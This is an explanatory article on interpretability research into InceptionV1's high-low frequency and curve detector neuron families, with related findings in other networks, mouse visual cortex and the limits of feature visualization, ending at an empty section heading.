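Feature visualization produces the same kind of image for all fifteen neurons, with a fine pattern on one side and a coarse one on the other. The researchers also optimised batches of deliberately different images to check whether the neurons responded to a second kind of stimulus. The images for neuron mixed3a 136 all kept the contrast in frequency but varied in other ways. Some contained further patterns, which probably lie outside the region that affects the neuron.

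The photographs that most strongly activate mixed3a 136 often show a sharp object in front of a blurred background. Examples include the metal lattice of a microphone, the feathers on a hummingbird's head and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. A camera lens focuses at one distance, so an object at that distance keeps its fine detail while the background loses it. The neuron also responds to patterns unrelated to focus, such as the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen and the text of a watermark.

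High-low frequency detectors can respond to a watermark, which lies on top of a photograph and does not mark the edge of any object in it. Schubert and colleagues conclude from cases like this that the neurons are not boundary detectors, even though they often respond at boundaries. The neurons are also sensitive to the direction of the change, so one that responds to fine texture on the left and blur on the right does not respond to the reverse, although both arrangements can mark the outline of an object.

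In a more controlled test, the researchers drew images whose two halves differed in spatial frequency. They rotated the images through 360 degrees and varied the ratio between the two frequencies to learn how large the difference had to be for the neurons to respond, and whether it affected their preferred orientation. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered all 360 degrees. Stripe detectors need to cover only 180 degrees, but a half-turn of a high-low pattern swaps its fine and coarse sides, so this family needs separate neurons for the two directions.

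### Two groups of input neurons

The weights show that InceptionV1 builds this family mainly from parts without an orientation, placing detectors of fine texture on one side and detectors of coarse texture on the other. A network could also build such a family by lining up parts that already have an orientation, such as small detectors of texture contrast.

The high-low frequency detector mixed3a 110 has a vertical dividing line. Most of the conv2d2 neurons with large weights to it fall into two groups, one that generally responds to fine textures and one that generally responds to coarse textures. One group excites it from the left half of its receptive field and inhibits it from the right half, and the other does the opposite. The other high-low frequency detectors have the same structure at different angles, with the same two groups of conv2d2 neurons.

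Schubert and colleagues found these groups by looking at the largest weights, then checked them with a method that uses all the weights.

### Non-negative matrix factorization

Matrix factorization approximates a large table of numbers by a product of smaller ones. Here the large table contains the weight *W* from each conv2d2 neuron *i* to each detector *d* at each relative position *p*. With two factors, the approximation is

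*W*(*i*, *d*, *p*) ≈ *h*(*i*) · *S*₁(*d*, *p*) + *l*(*i*) · *S*₂(*d*, *p*)

The lists *h* and *l* each have one entry per conv2d2 neuron, which gives the strength of the neuron's membership in that list's group. All the detectors share these lists. *S*₁ and *S*₂ each contain a small grid for every detector, showing where the corresponding group excites or inhibits it. An algorithm typically starts with random values, then reduces the squared error by alternately adjusting the grids with the lists fixed and the lists with the grids fixed.

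In standard non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), no number in the lists or grids may be negative. Schubert and colleagues used a one-sided version that applies this rule only to the lists. The grids may contain negative numbers because a group can inhibit a detector. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) applies a similar one-sided method, called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization, to language model activations.

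The table illustrates the rule with a hypothetical detector connected at two positions to two fine-texture neurons, F1 and F2, and two coarse-texture neurons, C1 and C2.

| Neuron | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2 | −2 |
| F2 | 1 | −1 |
| C1 | −2 | 2 |
| C2 | −1 | 1 |

If negative entries are allowed everywhere, a single factor, the list (2, 1, −2, −1) multiplied by the grid (1, −1), reproduces the table exactly. This is compact, but the list mixes fine and coarse neurons. If the list can't have negative entries, the simplest solution needs two factors, (2, 1, 0, 0) with the grid (1, −1) and (0, 0, 2, 1) with the grid (−1, 1). Each factor corresponds to one kind of neuron.

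Applying the method to the real weights gave a high-frequency factor and a low-frequency factor. Neither depends on just one neuron, since the fifth-largest entry in each list is more than half the size of the largest. The grids of the two factors are close to mirror images, with the low-frequency factor inhibiting a detector wherever the high-frequency factor excites it, and vice versa. Factors computed from conv2d1, one layer earlier, have the same arrangement, but that calculation ignores the ReLUs in between, so it is only a rough guide to what the network does.

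A factor is a weighted combination of neurons, so the researchers could test it with drawn images, as they would a single neuron. They filled each image with one texture and varied its frequency and angle. The high-frequency factor responded to fine textures and the low-frequency factor to coarse ones, and the angle made little difference. The high-frequency factor also responds slightly to bright green and magenta, which may be why the fine side of the visualizations contains only those colours.

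A bottleneck in InceptionV1 between conv2d2 and mixed3a could make the factors look cleaner than they are. There, a 1×1 convolution greatly reduces the number of channels before a 3×3 convolution is applied. This analysis uses the product of the two convolutions' weights, which *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata et al., 2021) calls expanded weights. Such a product already has a structure similar to a factorization. But Schubert and colleagues obtained similar factors in other networks without this bottleneck, so the bottleneck cannot be the whole explanation.

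Some inputs fit the account less well. For example, conv2d2 neuron 181 is a texture contrast detector, so it already responds to different textures on its two sides. If mixed3a 70 used this neuron to find short pieces of a dividing line, the weights between them should form a solid positive stripe down the middle. Instead, the weights follow the same pattern as those of the fine-texture group, perhaps with a slight positive bias. Schubert and colleagues suggest that neuron 181 may respond more strongly to high frequencies, in which case mixed3a 70 uses it as another fine-texture detector, regardless of its orientation.

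### A one-dimensional example

A row of sixteen pixels is enough to show how the two factors work together. Let + stand for a brightness of +1 (lighter than mid-grey) and − for −1 (darker). The left half of the row alternates at every pixel and the right half changes only once:

+ − + − + − + − + + + + − − − −

The two halves have the same average brightness. We can divide the row into four blocks of four pixels and call the pixels in each block *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. A fine-texture unit computes *H* = |*a* − *b* + *c* − *d*| / 4 for each block, and a coarse-texture unit computes *L* = |*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*| / 4. *H* is 1 and *L* is 0 in an alternating block, and these values are swapped in a uniformly light or dark block, so the four blocks give *H* = 1, 1, 0, 0 and *L* = 0, 0, 1, 1.

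The detector has weights of 1, 1, −1, −1 for *H* and the mirrored weights −1, −1, 1, 1 for *L*. Each set contributes 2, so the sum is 4. With a bias of −1 the output is 3. Other rows give less:

| Row | *H* | *L* | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Coarse left, fine right | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Fine throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
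| Light left half, dark right half | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine left, mid-grey right | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 |

The negative weights keep the detector from responding to a texture that fills the whole row. Without them, fine texture throughout would give a sum of 2 instead of 0. The fourth row has a strong edge in the middle that a Gabor filter would detect, but the high-low detector gives no output because the texture is the same on both sides.

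Swapping the two sets of weights produces a detector for fine texture on the right. In two dimensions, a network can detect the change in any other direction by placing the same two factors on either side of a tilted line. Olah and colleagues describe this as probably the simplest kind of circuit that produces rotated copies, because the inputs stay the same and only the arrangement of the weights rotates.

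### How later layers use them

The next layer, mixed3b, uses high-low frequency detectors mainly to help detect object boundaries. Mixed3b 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries. It has positive weights along a vertical line for both left-facing and right-facing high-low frequency detectors. In the one-dimensional example, adding the outputs of the detector and its mirror image gives 3 whichever side has the fine texture, and 0 if the texture is uniform. A boundary detector can therefore respond regardless of which side is fine, much as a complex Gabor detector responds regardless of which side is dark.

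Edges, colour contrasts and detectors for the ends of lines also excite mixed3b 345. This is the clearest difference between the two types of neuron, since a boundary detector combines several signs that one object has ended and another has begun, only one of which is a change in texture. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, suggest that high-low frequency detectors exist because they help with boundary detection, since training produces an early feature only if later layers benefit from it. They also list four larger versions in mixed4a, the layer after mixed3b.

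To measure how much mixed3b uses the detectors for boundaries, Schubert and colleagues ranked its neurons by the L2 norm of their weights from all fifteen detectors. Eight of the top twenty take part in some form of boundary detection, which makes it the largest single use but not a majority. Other mixed3b neurons that receive strong input respond to bumps, dents, lines, curves or an hourglass shape, and at least one compares the texture in the centre of a region with the texture around it. The ranking depends only on the size of the weights, so it does not show how often photographs activate those connections.

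Negative weights from the detectors are also useful. A change in texture across a line suggests that the two sides belong to different objects, so a negative weight can inhibit a neuron that responds to one continuous region there. Mixed3b 314, which detects double boundaries, has strong positive weights where a boundary should be and strong negative weights where the object should continue.

These connections are easy to overlook if a researcher skips the layer in between. Voss and colleagues calculated the expanded weights from conv2d2 neurons directly to mixed3b 345 and found almost nothing, even for conv2d2 89, which strongly influences the high-low frequency detectors. In the example, the fine-texture weights are 1, 1, −1, −1 for one detector and −1, −1, 1, 1 for its mirror image, so they add up to zero at every position. Fine texture still affects the boundary detector because the ReLU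 after each high-low frequency detector, which expanded weights don't include, removes the negative response before the two can cancel.

NMF has a related limitation. When applied to the inputs of a boundary detector, the basic method groups high-low frequency detectors of both directions into a single factor, which hides that the network treats them as alternatives.

### Other networks

Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other convolutional networks. They compared the layers by depth, which they defined as a layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

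| Network | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

Each network has its own family of detectors covering the full circle, although the exact angles differ. The matches are single neurons, so finding them didn't require searching for a favourable combination. The construction also recurs in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3 (another relative of InceptionV1), where NMF again gave one high-frequency and one low-frequency factor with nearly mirrored grids. These networks were all trained on ImageNet, but a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places also has candidate detectors for at least three directions.

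The similar depth and construction together are better evidence than a resemblance between visualizations. But the researchers picked the examples by eye and did not measure what fraction of networks have the feature.

In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for the feature in the activations of whole layers rather than in particular neurons. They collected the ImageNet photographs that most strongly activate InceptionV1's high-low frequency detectors and mixed them with an equal number of random photographs. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations of one layer, to separate the two sets in a ResNet-18 they had trained on a tenth of ImageNet. The probe was most accurate at intermediate layers and less accurate at the first and last ones. Its accuracy did not change when they removed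 the 10,000 training images that most influenced its answers and retrained the network, so the feature does not seem to depend on a small set of photographs.

The peak was in the third of ResNet-18's four stages. That stage ends about 70 percent of the way through the network, much later than the layers in the table above. A probe can detect information that later layers have inherited or combined with other information, so the layer where it does best may not be the one that contains the detectors. The test set had only 20 images, so each image changes the accuracy by five percentage points. Konz and colleagues also point out that most of the selected photographs contain an object boundary, so a probe that had learned to recognise any boundary might do well without using texture.

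There is less evidence for vision transformers. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a survey in which people labelled 6,600 features from three of these models. The low-level features that the models share with convolutional networks include edges, curves and low-frequency textures. A low-frequency texture feature resembles one of the two components of a high-low frequency detector, but it does not compare the frequencies on two sides of its receptive field.

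### Two-part receptive fields in the mouse

Schubert and colleagues speculated that changes in frequency might be a common cue in natural vision too. Five years later, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2026) described cells that partly fit this idea. The cells are in the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex that processes images.

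Their experiment applies feature visualization to a living brain by using a trained network to model its cells. On the first day, an awake mouse looked at 5,100 photographs for half a second each while a microscope recorded thousands of V1 cells, using a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. Overnight, the researchers trained four small convolutional networks to predict every cell's response to any image. For photographs outside the training set, the median correlation between predicted and measured responses was 0.71 after correcting for noise, across 33,714 cells from 14 mice.

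The researchers used the trained networks to compute the image that should excite a given cell the most. They then computed 20 images for the same cell that were as different from one another as possible, each with a predicted response of at least 85 percent of the maximum. When they applied this procedure to simulated cells, the images for a simple cell were nearly identical and those for a complex cell showed the same stripes in different positions, as expected.

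An image optimised on a model may work only because of the model's errors, so on the second day the mouse saw the computed images while the microscope recorded the same cells. In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75 percent of the response to the best image, below the predicted 85. The researchers also showed control images that differed less from the best image, pixel by pixel, than the varied images did. Randomly changed versions of the best image produced only 55 percent of the response to the varied images, and similar-looking pieces of photographs produced 63 percent. The cells therefore tolerate particular kinds of change rather than any small change.

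For many cells, one part of the receptive field contained the same pattern at the same position in all 20 images, while the other part contained different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues tested this description by building new images, with the constant part copied from the best image and the rest filled with random pieces of a texture. In the mice, these images produced 86 percent of the response to the original varied images. When texture filled the whole receptive field, the response was only 31 percent. Removing either part from the best image also weakened the response, to 74 percent without the constant pattern and 33 percent without the texture.

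The two parts also differ in spatial frequency. In about 77 percent of 1,200 randomly chosen cells, the texture part preferred higher frequencies than the constant part, and in about 5 percent it preferred lower ones. To test whether this difference could help cells detect boundaries, the researchers used photographs of birds with hand-marked outlines and replaced the bird and its background with gratings. The trained networks predicted that 99.1 percent of cells would prefer an image with a boundary to a uniform grating. The two sides of the preferred image differed only in frequency for 39.2 percent of cells, only in orientation for 21.6 percent, and in both for 38.3 percent. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a uniform grating. The bird experiment is weaker evidence than the recordings because it took place entirely in the model, especially since the model had learned from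 ordinary photographs and not from bird-shaped gratings.

Ding and colleagues say the cells closely parallel high-low frequency detectors. The parallel holds for the division into two sides and the usual difference in frequency, but not for what each side responds to. In InceptionV1, both factors combine many neurons and mostly ignore the angle of the texture, so one coarse pattern should do about as well as another. In the mouse, replacing the constant pattern with random pieces of photographs reduced the response to 55 percent. The one-dimensional detector would behave more like a mouse cell if its right half responded to four light pixels followed by four dark ones but not to the reverse.

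Even the texture side of a mouse cell is selective. Textures that suited other cells reduced the response to 74 percent, whereas InceptionV1's high-frequency factor responds to fine texture in general. Ding and colleagues also examined the cells individually, not as a family of rotated copies. V1 cells range continuously from simple to complex in how much variation they tolerate, so the two-part cells do not form a sharply defined group like the fifteen neurons listed in mixed3a.

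The study includes some evidence about wiring, from a mouse in which other researchers had recorded V1 activity and mapped individual connections. Cells tended to tolerate more variation than the cells that sent them signals. On a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the average increase was 0.16 for connected pairs and 0.14 for pairs that passed close to each other without connecting. The difference is small, and the signals came from only 19 cells. The result fits the idea that tolerant cells combine signals from less tolerant ones, but it does not show whether the mouse has separate groups of fine-texture and coarse-texture inputs like those in conv2d2.

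## Curve detectors and the test for rotated copies

The fifteen high-low frequency detectors cover the full circle, but that doesn't show they are rotated copies of one detector, since unrelated detectors could cover it too. Researchers have tested for rotated copies most thoroughly in another family, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b. Each responds to arcs that bulge in one direction, with a radius of around 60 pixels. An arc looks the same only after a full turn, so this family also has to cover 360 degrees.

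Cammarata and colleagues chose curve detectors because researchers disagreed about whether neurons detect anything people can name. According to Olah and colleagues, many researchers find it almost trivial that some neurons do, while many others suspect that a supposed dog detector only responds to a texture that dogs usually have. Curves are a small step beyond Gabor filters, which both sides accept, and a computer can draw as many as an experiment needs. The team expected to study the ten neurons for a week, but the work took months.

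### What the claim requires

Each neuron has to respond to curves themselves and not to something that often accompanies them, such as a clock face. No other kind of image should activate it much. And when a curve rotates, the activity should pass from one neuron to the next, with every neuron responding in the same way relative to its own preferred angle. If *r*ᵢ(θ) is the response of neuron *i* to a curve at angle θ, and θᵢ is the angle it prefers, there should be a single function *r* such that

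*r*ᵢ(θ) = *r*(θ − θᵢ)

for all ten neurons. Their tuning curves then have the same shape and differ only in position.

Neurons that respond one after another as an arc turns are not necessarily rotated copies of one curve detector. A set of complex Gabor detectors at different orientations would do the same, because the middle of an arc is nearly straight, although each would respond twice per turn. Ten neurons that all detect curves might not be rotated copies either, since one might respond only to the rims of plates and another only to wheels.

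### One neuron's responses to photographs

Some experiments needed a lot of manual work, so Cammarata and colleagues concentrated on one neuron, mixed3b 379. It fires in 11 percent of cases in the dataset. Its average value before the ReLU is about −200, so it is usually far from firing. Its positive activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, in which each equal increase in activation divides the number of cases by the same factor.

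The content of sampled photographs changes gradually with the curve detector's activation. The strongest responses come from curves close to the one in the neuron's feature visualization. Weak positive responses come from curves that are too flat, slightly turned or otherwise flawed. Before the ReLU, activations near zero come mostly from straight lines and images without arcs, along with some curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative values come from curves more than 45 degrees off, so these curves inhibit the neuron more than images with no curve do.

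Nick Cammarata then drew a fixed number of images from each 100-unit range of activation and labelled them by hand, more than 800 in all, without seeing the activations. He compared them with the curve in the neuron's feature visualization and sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves at an opposing angle. The labels matched different ranges of activation well.

The labeller still classed some images that activated the neuron as unrelated. To find out why, the researchers multiplied each mixed3a neuron's activation by its weight to mixed3b 379, which shows how much each input contributed, and made pictures of the result. Many of the pictures showed faint curves that the labeller had missed. After hundreds of images, he had begun to see afterimages of curves and could no longer tell whether the faint ones were real. The labels also come from a single person who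 knew the hypothesis, and they cover one neuron out of ten.

### Why weight the responses by their strength?

Curves and imperfect curves account for 55 percent of the neuron's expected activation, which is its average output over the dataset. The researchers multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs to get that level's contribution to the average, then used the hand labels to find what fraction of each contribution comes from curves.

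A simple count would have given a different impression, because clear curves are rare in photographs. Strong responses are too rare to see on an ordinary plot of how often each activation occurs. The neuron responds weakly or not at all to most of the cases labelled as curves. Cammarata and colleagues think this is at least partly due to labelling errors, so they did not publish a precision-recall curve, which plots the share of detections that are correct against the share of curves the detector finds.

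Suppose 100 out of 100,000 images contain a matching curve, and the neuron responds strongly to those images only. If the labeller wrongly marks one percent of the other images as curves, that adds 999 false curves. The neuron then appears to miss 91 percent of the labelled curves, even though it responded to every real one.

If positive activations follow an exponential distribution, cases above *t* times the average positive activation make up e⁻ᵗ of all firing cases. Weighting each case by its activation raises that share to (1 + *t*)e⁻ᵗ.

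| Activation above | Share of firing cases | Share of summed activation |
|---|---|---|
| the average | 37% | 74% |
| 2 times the average | 14% | 41% |
| 3 times the average | 5% | 20% |
| 5 times the average | 0.7% | 4% |

The weighting gives strong responses more influence, but the strongest, which have the clearest labels, still contribute little, so the measure is not biased toward a high figure.

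Strong activations also have a larger effect on later neurons. A later neuron multiplies each activation by a weight, so an activation of 400 changes that neuron's input eight times as much as an activation of 50. Cammarata and colleagues add that strong activations may matter even more than this, because max pooling passes on only the largest value in a neighbourhood.

Direct measurements suggest that weak responses also matter. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) set one channel of ResNet-50 at a time to zero and recorded how the network's accuracy and error changed on each image. In the first convolution, the 10 percent of images that activated a channel most accounted for only 12 percent of the total effect. The figure was 15 to 17 percent in the next two stages and 39 percent in the last. They ranked images by a channel's average activation over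 all positions, which combines strong responses at a few positions with no response at many others, so the result does not show how much one strong response at one position matters. But it is a good reason not to dismiss the other 45 percent of mixed3b 379's expected activation as noise.

The 55 percent figure also measures only how often a curve is present when the neuron is active, and a label that is too broad can score well on that. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires for cats and dogs. Every image that activates it contains a pet, and therefore an animal, so both labels get a perfect score. "Contains an edge" would likewise score at least as well as "contains a curve" for mixed3b 379.

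Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by removing half of the correct labels at random or adding wrong ones, since a useful score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed, including correlation and intersection over union, which divides the number of cases with both the label and the activation by the number with either. Weighting by activation is better than counting, but 55 percent is not enough to score the label "curve detector". We also need to know how the neuron responds when a curve is present, which is easier to test by controlling the curves.

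### Rotating photographs

Cammarata and colleagues took photographs that excite one curve detector, rotated them and recorded the responses of the whole family of curve detectors. Chris Olah had made early versions of these response plots in 2018. The group also credits the neuroscientist Brian Wandell, who pressed them in 2019 about tuning curves and the importance of studying families of neurons.

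Each neuron's response formed a roughly Gaussian bump around its preferred angle. As the photographs rotated, one neuron stopped firing and the next one started. The photographs kept their colours, textures and backgrounds, so this pattern does not depend on using simple drawings.

The test is better evidence for the order of the neurons than for the exact shape of their tuning curves. A photograph chosen because it excites one neuron may contain details that especially suit that neuron, which would make its bump taller than its neighbours'. The researchers also compared the bumps by eye. So the plots support a common function *r*, but they do not show how much the neurons deviate from it.

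### Drawn curves, angles and fills

Drawings remove the selection problem because nobody has to choose them for a particular neuron. The researchers drew curves at many orientations and curvatures and plotted each neuron's response as a heat map. The best of these simple drawings raised the activation to as much as 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. This measures how unusual the response is compared with responses to photographs, which seldom contain clean, isolated arcs.

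The strong responses form a rough triangle on the heat map because the neurons respond to a wider range of orientations when the curve is tighter. An arc 90 pixels long turns through 29 degrees if its radius is 180 pixels, 86 degrees if its radius is 60, and 172 degrees if its radius is 30. A tight arc therefore contains pieces that match several detectors, and a full circle contains pieces that match all of them. A straight edge is a curve with an infinite radius, and the detectors respond partially to edges in a narrow band of orientations.

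That partial response suggests that the neurons might respond to any shape with roughly the right orientation. Sharp angles, made of two straight lines that meet at a corner, can test this. The heat map for angles shows two lines of weaker activation instead of a triangle. Each line appears where one arm of the angle lines up with the preferred curve. The lines meet where the whole angle most resembles that curve, and the response is strongest there. The researchers also drew a series of shapes between an angle and an arc. With each rounder shape, the peak grew stronger and the space between the two lines gradually filled in. The neurons therefore respond to the bend as well as to the straight pieces.

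Filling in the shapes or changing their colour made little difference, though the neurons respond slightly more when the two sides of a curve have different colours.

Gorton repeated the drawn-curve test on the same neurons four years later and found the same division of orientations between them. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* adds some evidence from vision transformers, a newer kind of model. It applies the test to their curve-detecting features, using images with a drawn curve in every patch, and records the highest activation for each angle over all patches and curvatures. This is a reasonable way to find the angles a feature responds to, but it hides any curvature or position at which the response drops.

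### Gaps and double curves

In a radial tuning curve, direction from the centre of a circle shows the stimulus angle and distance shows the neuron's response, so each curve detector appears as a petal. The ten petals in mixed3b are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. Even spacing would put them 36 degrees apart.

The size of a gap matters because the tuning curves are narrow. If each were a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a curve oriented midway between the preferred orientations of two neurons would produce 67 percent of the maximum response in both if those orientations were 36 degrees apart, but only 20 percent if they were 72 degrees apart. So at some angles, activity does not shift smoothly from one neuron to the next as a curve rotates, and the ten neurons are an incomplete set of rotated copies.

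Double curve detectors, which the researchers had left out of the family, help fill the gaps in its range of orientations. Each responds to curves at two quite different orientations, so it cannot be a rotated copy of a single curve detector, because rotation never turns one preferred angle into two. Gorton suspected that double curve detectors combine two separate features, and later found features for single curves that fill several of the gaps.

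The family also depends on the layer. Neurons in mixed4a, the next layer, still respond to curves, but often to curves on particular objects. Mixed4a 406 seems to prefer upward-facing curves, but it also responds, confusingly, at two other angles. In photographs, it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Its odd tuning curve makes sense for a tilted circle in three dimensions, and calling the neuron a curve detector would be misleading.

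### Echoes

Another irregularity is that curve detectors in the two layers before mixed3b respond to one range of angles and, more weakly, to the range 180 degrees away. Cammarata and colleagues call these weaker responses echoes, and the mixed3b curve detectors don't have them.

Geometry may explain part of this. An arc and a copy of it rotated by 180 degrees bend in opposite directions but are parallel in the middle. Over the 19 pixels that a conv2d2 neuron covers, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by less than one pixel, so it is hard to distinguish from its rotated copy. Over 91 pixels, the widest receptive field in mixed3b, it departs by about 21 pixels. A tighter arc is easier to distinguish from its copy, but the problem remains to some degree.

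People show a similar pattern. After someone has looked at one curve for a while, the next one appears to have a different curvature. Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) varied the angle between the two curves and found that the effect was largest at zero degrees. It fell off like a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 16 degrees, then rose to a second, smaller peak at 180 degrees. The same confusion appears in people and InceptionV1, though this does not show that the brain computes curves as InceptionV1 does.

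Echoes are consistent with rotated copies, because every member of a family can have one in the same relative position. However, they make each neuron's output ambiguous. *Structuring Sparsity* later describes responses that repeat every 180 degrees as one component of a continuous code for orientation.

### Combing

The mixed3b neurons respond more strongly if short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. This effect, called combing, is visible in the feature visualizations. It also occurs in line detectors and in curve detectors from other networks, including ones trained to recognise places. There is weak evidence for it in animals too. When another team used a method similar to feature visualization on a cell in area V4 of a macaque's visual cortex, one of the most effective images was a circle with lines pointing outwards.

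Nobody has established why combing happens. The lines may be common in photographs of curves, since wheels have spokes and clocks have marks around the rim. They might help the network detect fur. Cammarata and colleagues also suggest that combing is a side effect of how the network checks that a curve is not part of a repeating texture, such as a set of parallel stripes.

A network can perform that check by giving the curve detector positive weights from detectors of perpendicular lines. Stripes parallel to the curve inhibit those perpendicular detectors, which reduces the excitation they send to the curve detector. This loss is limited because a ReLU output cannot fall below zero, so a few nearby stripes cannot eliminate a strong response to a curve. However, the same weights also cause perpendicular lines to excite the curve detector, whether or not that helps the network.

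Combing is evidence against the simplest description of these neurons, which is that they detect only curves. The neurons can still be a family of rotated copies, as long as the preferred teeth rotate with the curve.

### Sharp changes in the response

The triangles on the heat maps have wispy edges and streaks. A tiny change in a curve's orientation or curvature, barely visible in the drawing, can move the activation by several standard deviations. The same problem already occurs in the Gabor family in conv2d1.

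This is a more serious problem for the equation above. Two neurons may have the same broad bump but quite different streaks, and then the equation holds only after some smoothing. Cammarata and colleagues varied only two properties of a simple drawing, and they expect that changing individual pixels freely would expose worse weaknesses.

### The reliability of feature visualizations

When the researchers optimised images to activate the curve detectors, they got curves every time, even when they added a term that rewarded variety among the images. They treat this as evidence that the curves themselves cause the activation. Later work has made this kind of evidence less convincing on its own.

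Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show almost anything. They added a small classifier to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from images being optimized. Each altered unit gives its normal output for photographs but passes on another unit's output for optimized images. All the last-layer visualizations were then wrong, while the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. In ResNet-50 they used no classifier and instead added weights that have an effect only at the very high activations that optimization reaches. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the accuracy did not change.

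Nobody has tampered with the curve detectors in this way, so a second experiment on an ordinary InceptionV1 is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues optimised images to visualize the last-layer units, each of which represents one category, and compared how the network processes these images and real photographs of the same category. Throughout the first two thirds of the network, an optimised cat image produced activations about as similar to those for cat photographs as to those for photographs of unrelated things.

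Mixed3b lies in that part of the network, but the experiment did not visualise mixed3b neurons. An image optimised to activate a cat unit can succeed even if it gets the fur and edges wrong. A curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels, so there are fewer intermediate layers where an optimised image could produce different activations from a natural one. This makes the problem less likely for curves but doesn't rule it out.

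Geirhos and colleagues also proved more generally that knowing which images produce a function's highest and lowest values is not enough to predict its value for any other image, because a different function can have the same extremes. This is true even if the function is known to be piecewise linear, like a network built from convolutions and ReLUs. If the function is known to change slowly as the image changes, one can at least predict whether a value is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The streaks on the heat maps suggest that curve detectors do not change that slowly.

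Visualizations can still be informative without such a guarantee. In an experiment in Borowski (2020), *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, people used them to predict a network's activations and were right 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing. They did even better with photographs that strongly activate the same channel. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to form hypotheses rather than confirm them, and combining them with other methods.

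Photographs also give a biased picture if researchers look only at those with activations above a cut-off. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that such collections consist largely of images just above the cut-off, so moving it slightly can change much of the collection. For an exponential distribution like that of mixed3b 379, 63 percent of the images above any cut-off exceed it by less than the average positive activation. Zhou and colleagues propose giving natural images a weight that rises smoothly with activation, and they use a generative model to sample from the weighted distribution. They tested this on DINOv3, a recent vision transformer.

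The hand-labelled images avoid the cut-off problem because they come from the whole range of activations. They depend partly on feature visualization, which supplied the reference curve, but if that curve had been misleading, the labels probably would not have matched the activations so well. The explanation for the images labelled as unrelated depends more heavily on feature visualization, because optimisation produced the pictures that revealed faint curves in those images. The 55 percent figure is therefore more reliable than the suggestion that much of the remainder consists of missed curves.

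The tests with rotated photographs and drawn curves do not rely on optimised images. They also show how the neurons respond to flatter, tilted and angular shapes, which an image optimised to maximise activation cannot show. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) add further support in *Curve Circuits*. They set the weights of a small network by hand, and its artificial neurons respond to drawn curves much as the natural ones do across a range of radii and orientations. Even without feature visualizations, there would be good evidence that the ten neurons detect curves at different angles. The evidence that they do nothing else is weaker, because the drawings covered only a few kinds of shape, and one person's labels for one neuron leave almost half of its expected activation unexplained.

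## The transformations that relate members of a feature family

Curve detectors must cover 360 degrees but stripe detectors only 180, because a half turn changes a curve and leaves stripes unchanged. The number of versions of a pattern (its orbit size) equals the number of transformations in the group divided by the number that leave the pattern unchanged (its stabilizer size). This rule also applies to mirror images and colour changes, and it prevents double counting when two kinds of change have the same effect.

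### Symmetry and family size

Rotating a feature by multiples of 22.5 degrees gives up to 16 distinct versions. A curve has all 16, because only a full turn brings it back to itself. A line has 8, because a half-turn also leaves it unchanged. A cross-hatch, with two sets of parallel lines at right angles, looks the same after every quarter-turn and has 4. A circle looks the same after any rotation and has 1.

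Mirror images double the group to 32 transformations, but they do not double every family:

| Pattern | Rotations that leave it unchanged | Versions under rotation | Versions under rotation and reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiral | 1 | 16 | 32 |
| Curve | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| High-low frequency border | 1 | 16 | 16 |
| S-curve | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Line | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross-hatch | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Circle | 16 | 1 | 1 |

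Reflecting a curve gives the same curve at another angle, so reflection adds no variants beyond those rotation produces. But reflecting an S gives a backwards S, which no rotation of the original can produce.

InceptionV1's features follow this pattern. Olah and colleagues report families that repeat after 180 degrees because of their symmetry, and hatch-texture detectors that repeat after 90 degrees. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) later found the difference between curves and lines with an automatic method.

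The researcher chooses the number 16. InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors and fifteen high-low frequency detectors. The number of neurons in a family depends on the range of angles the family has to cover, which is determined by symmetry, and on how closely the network spaces the neurons.

### Scale, hue and reflection

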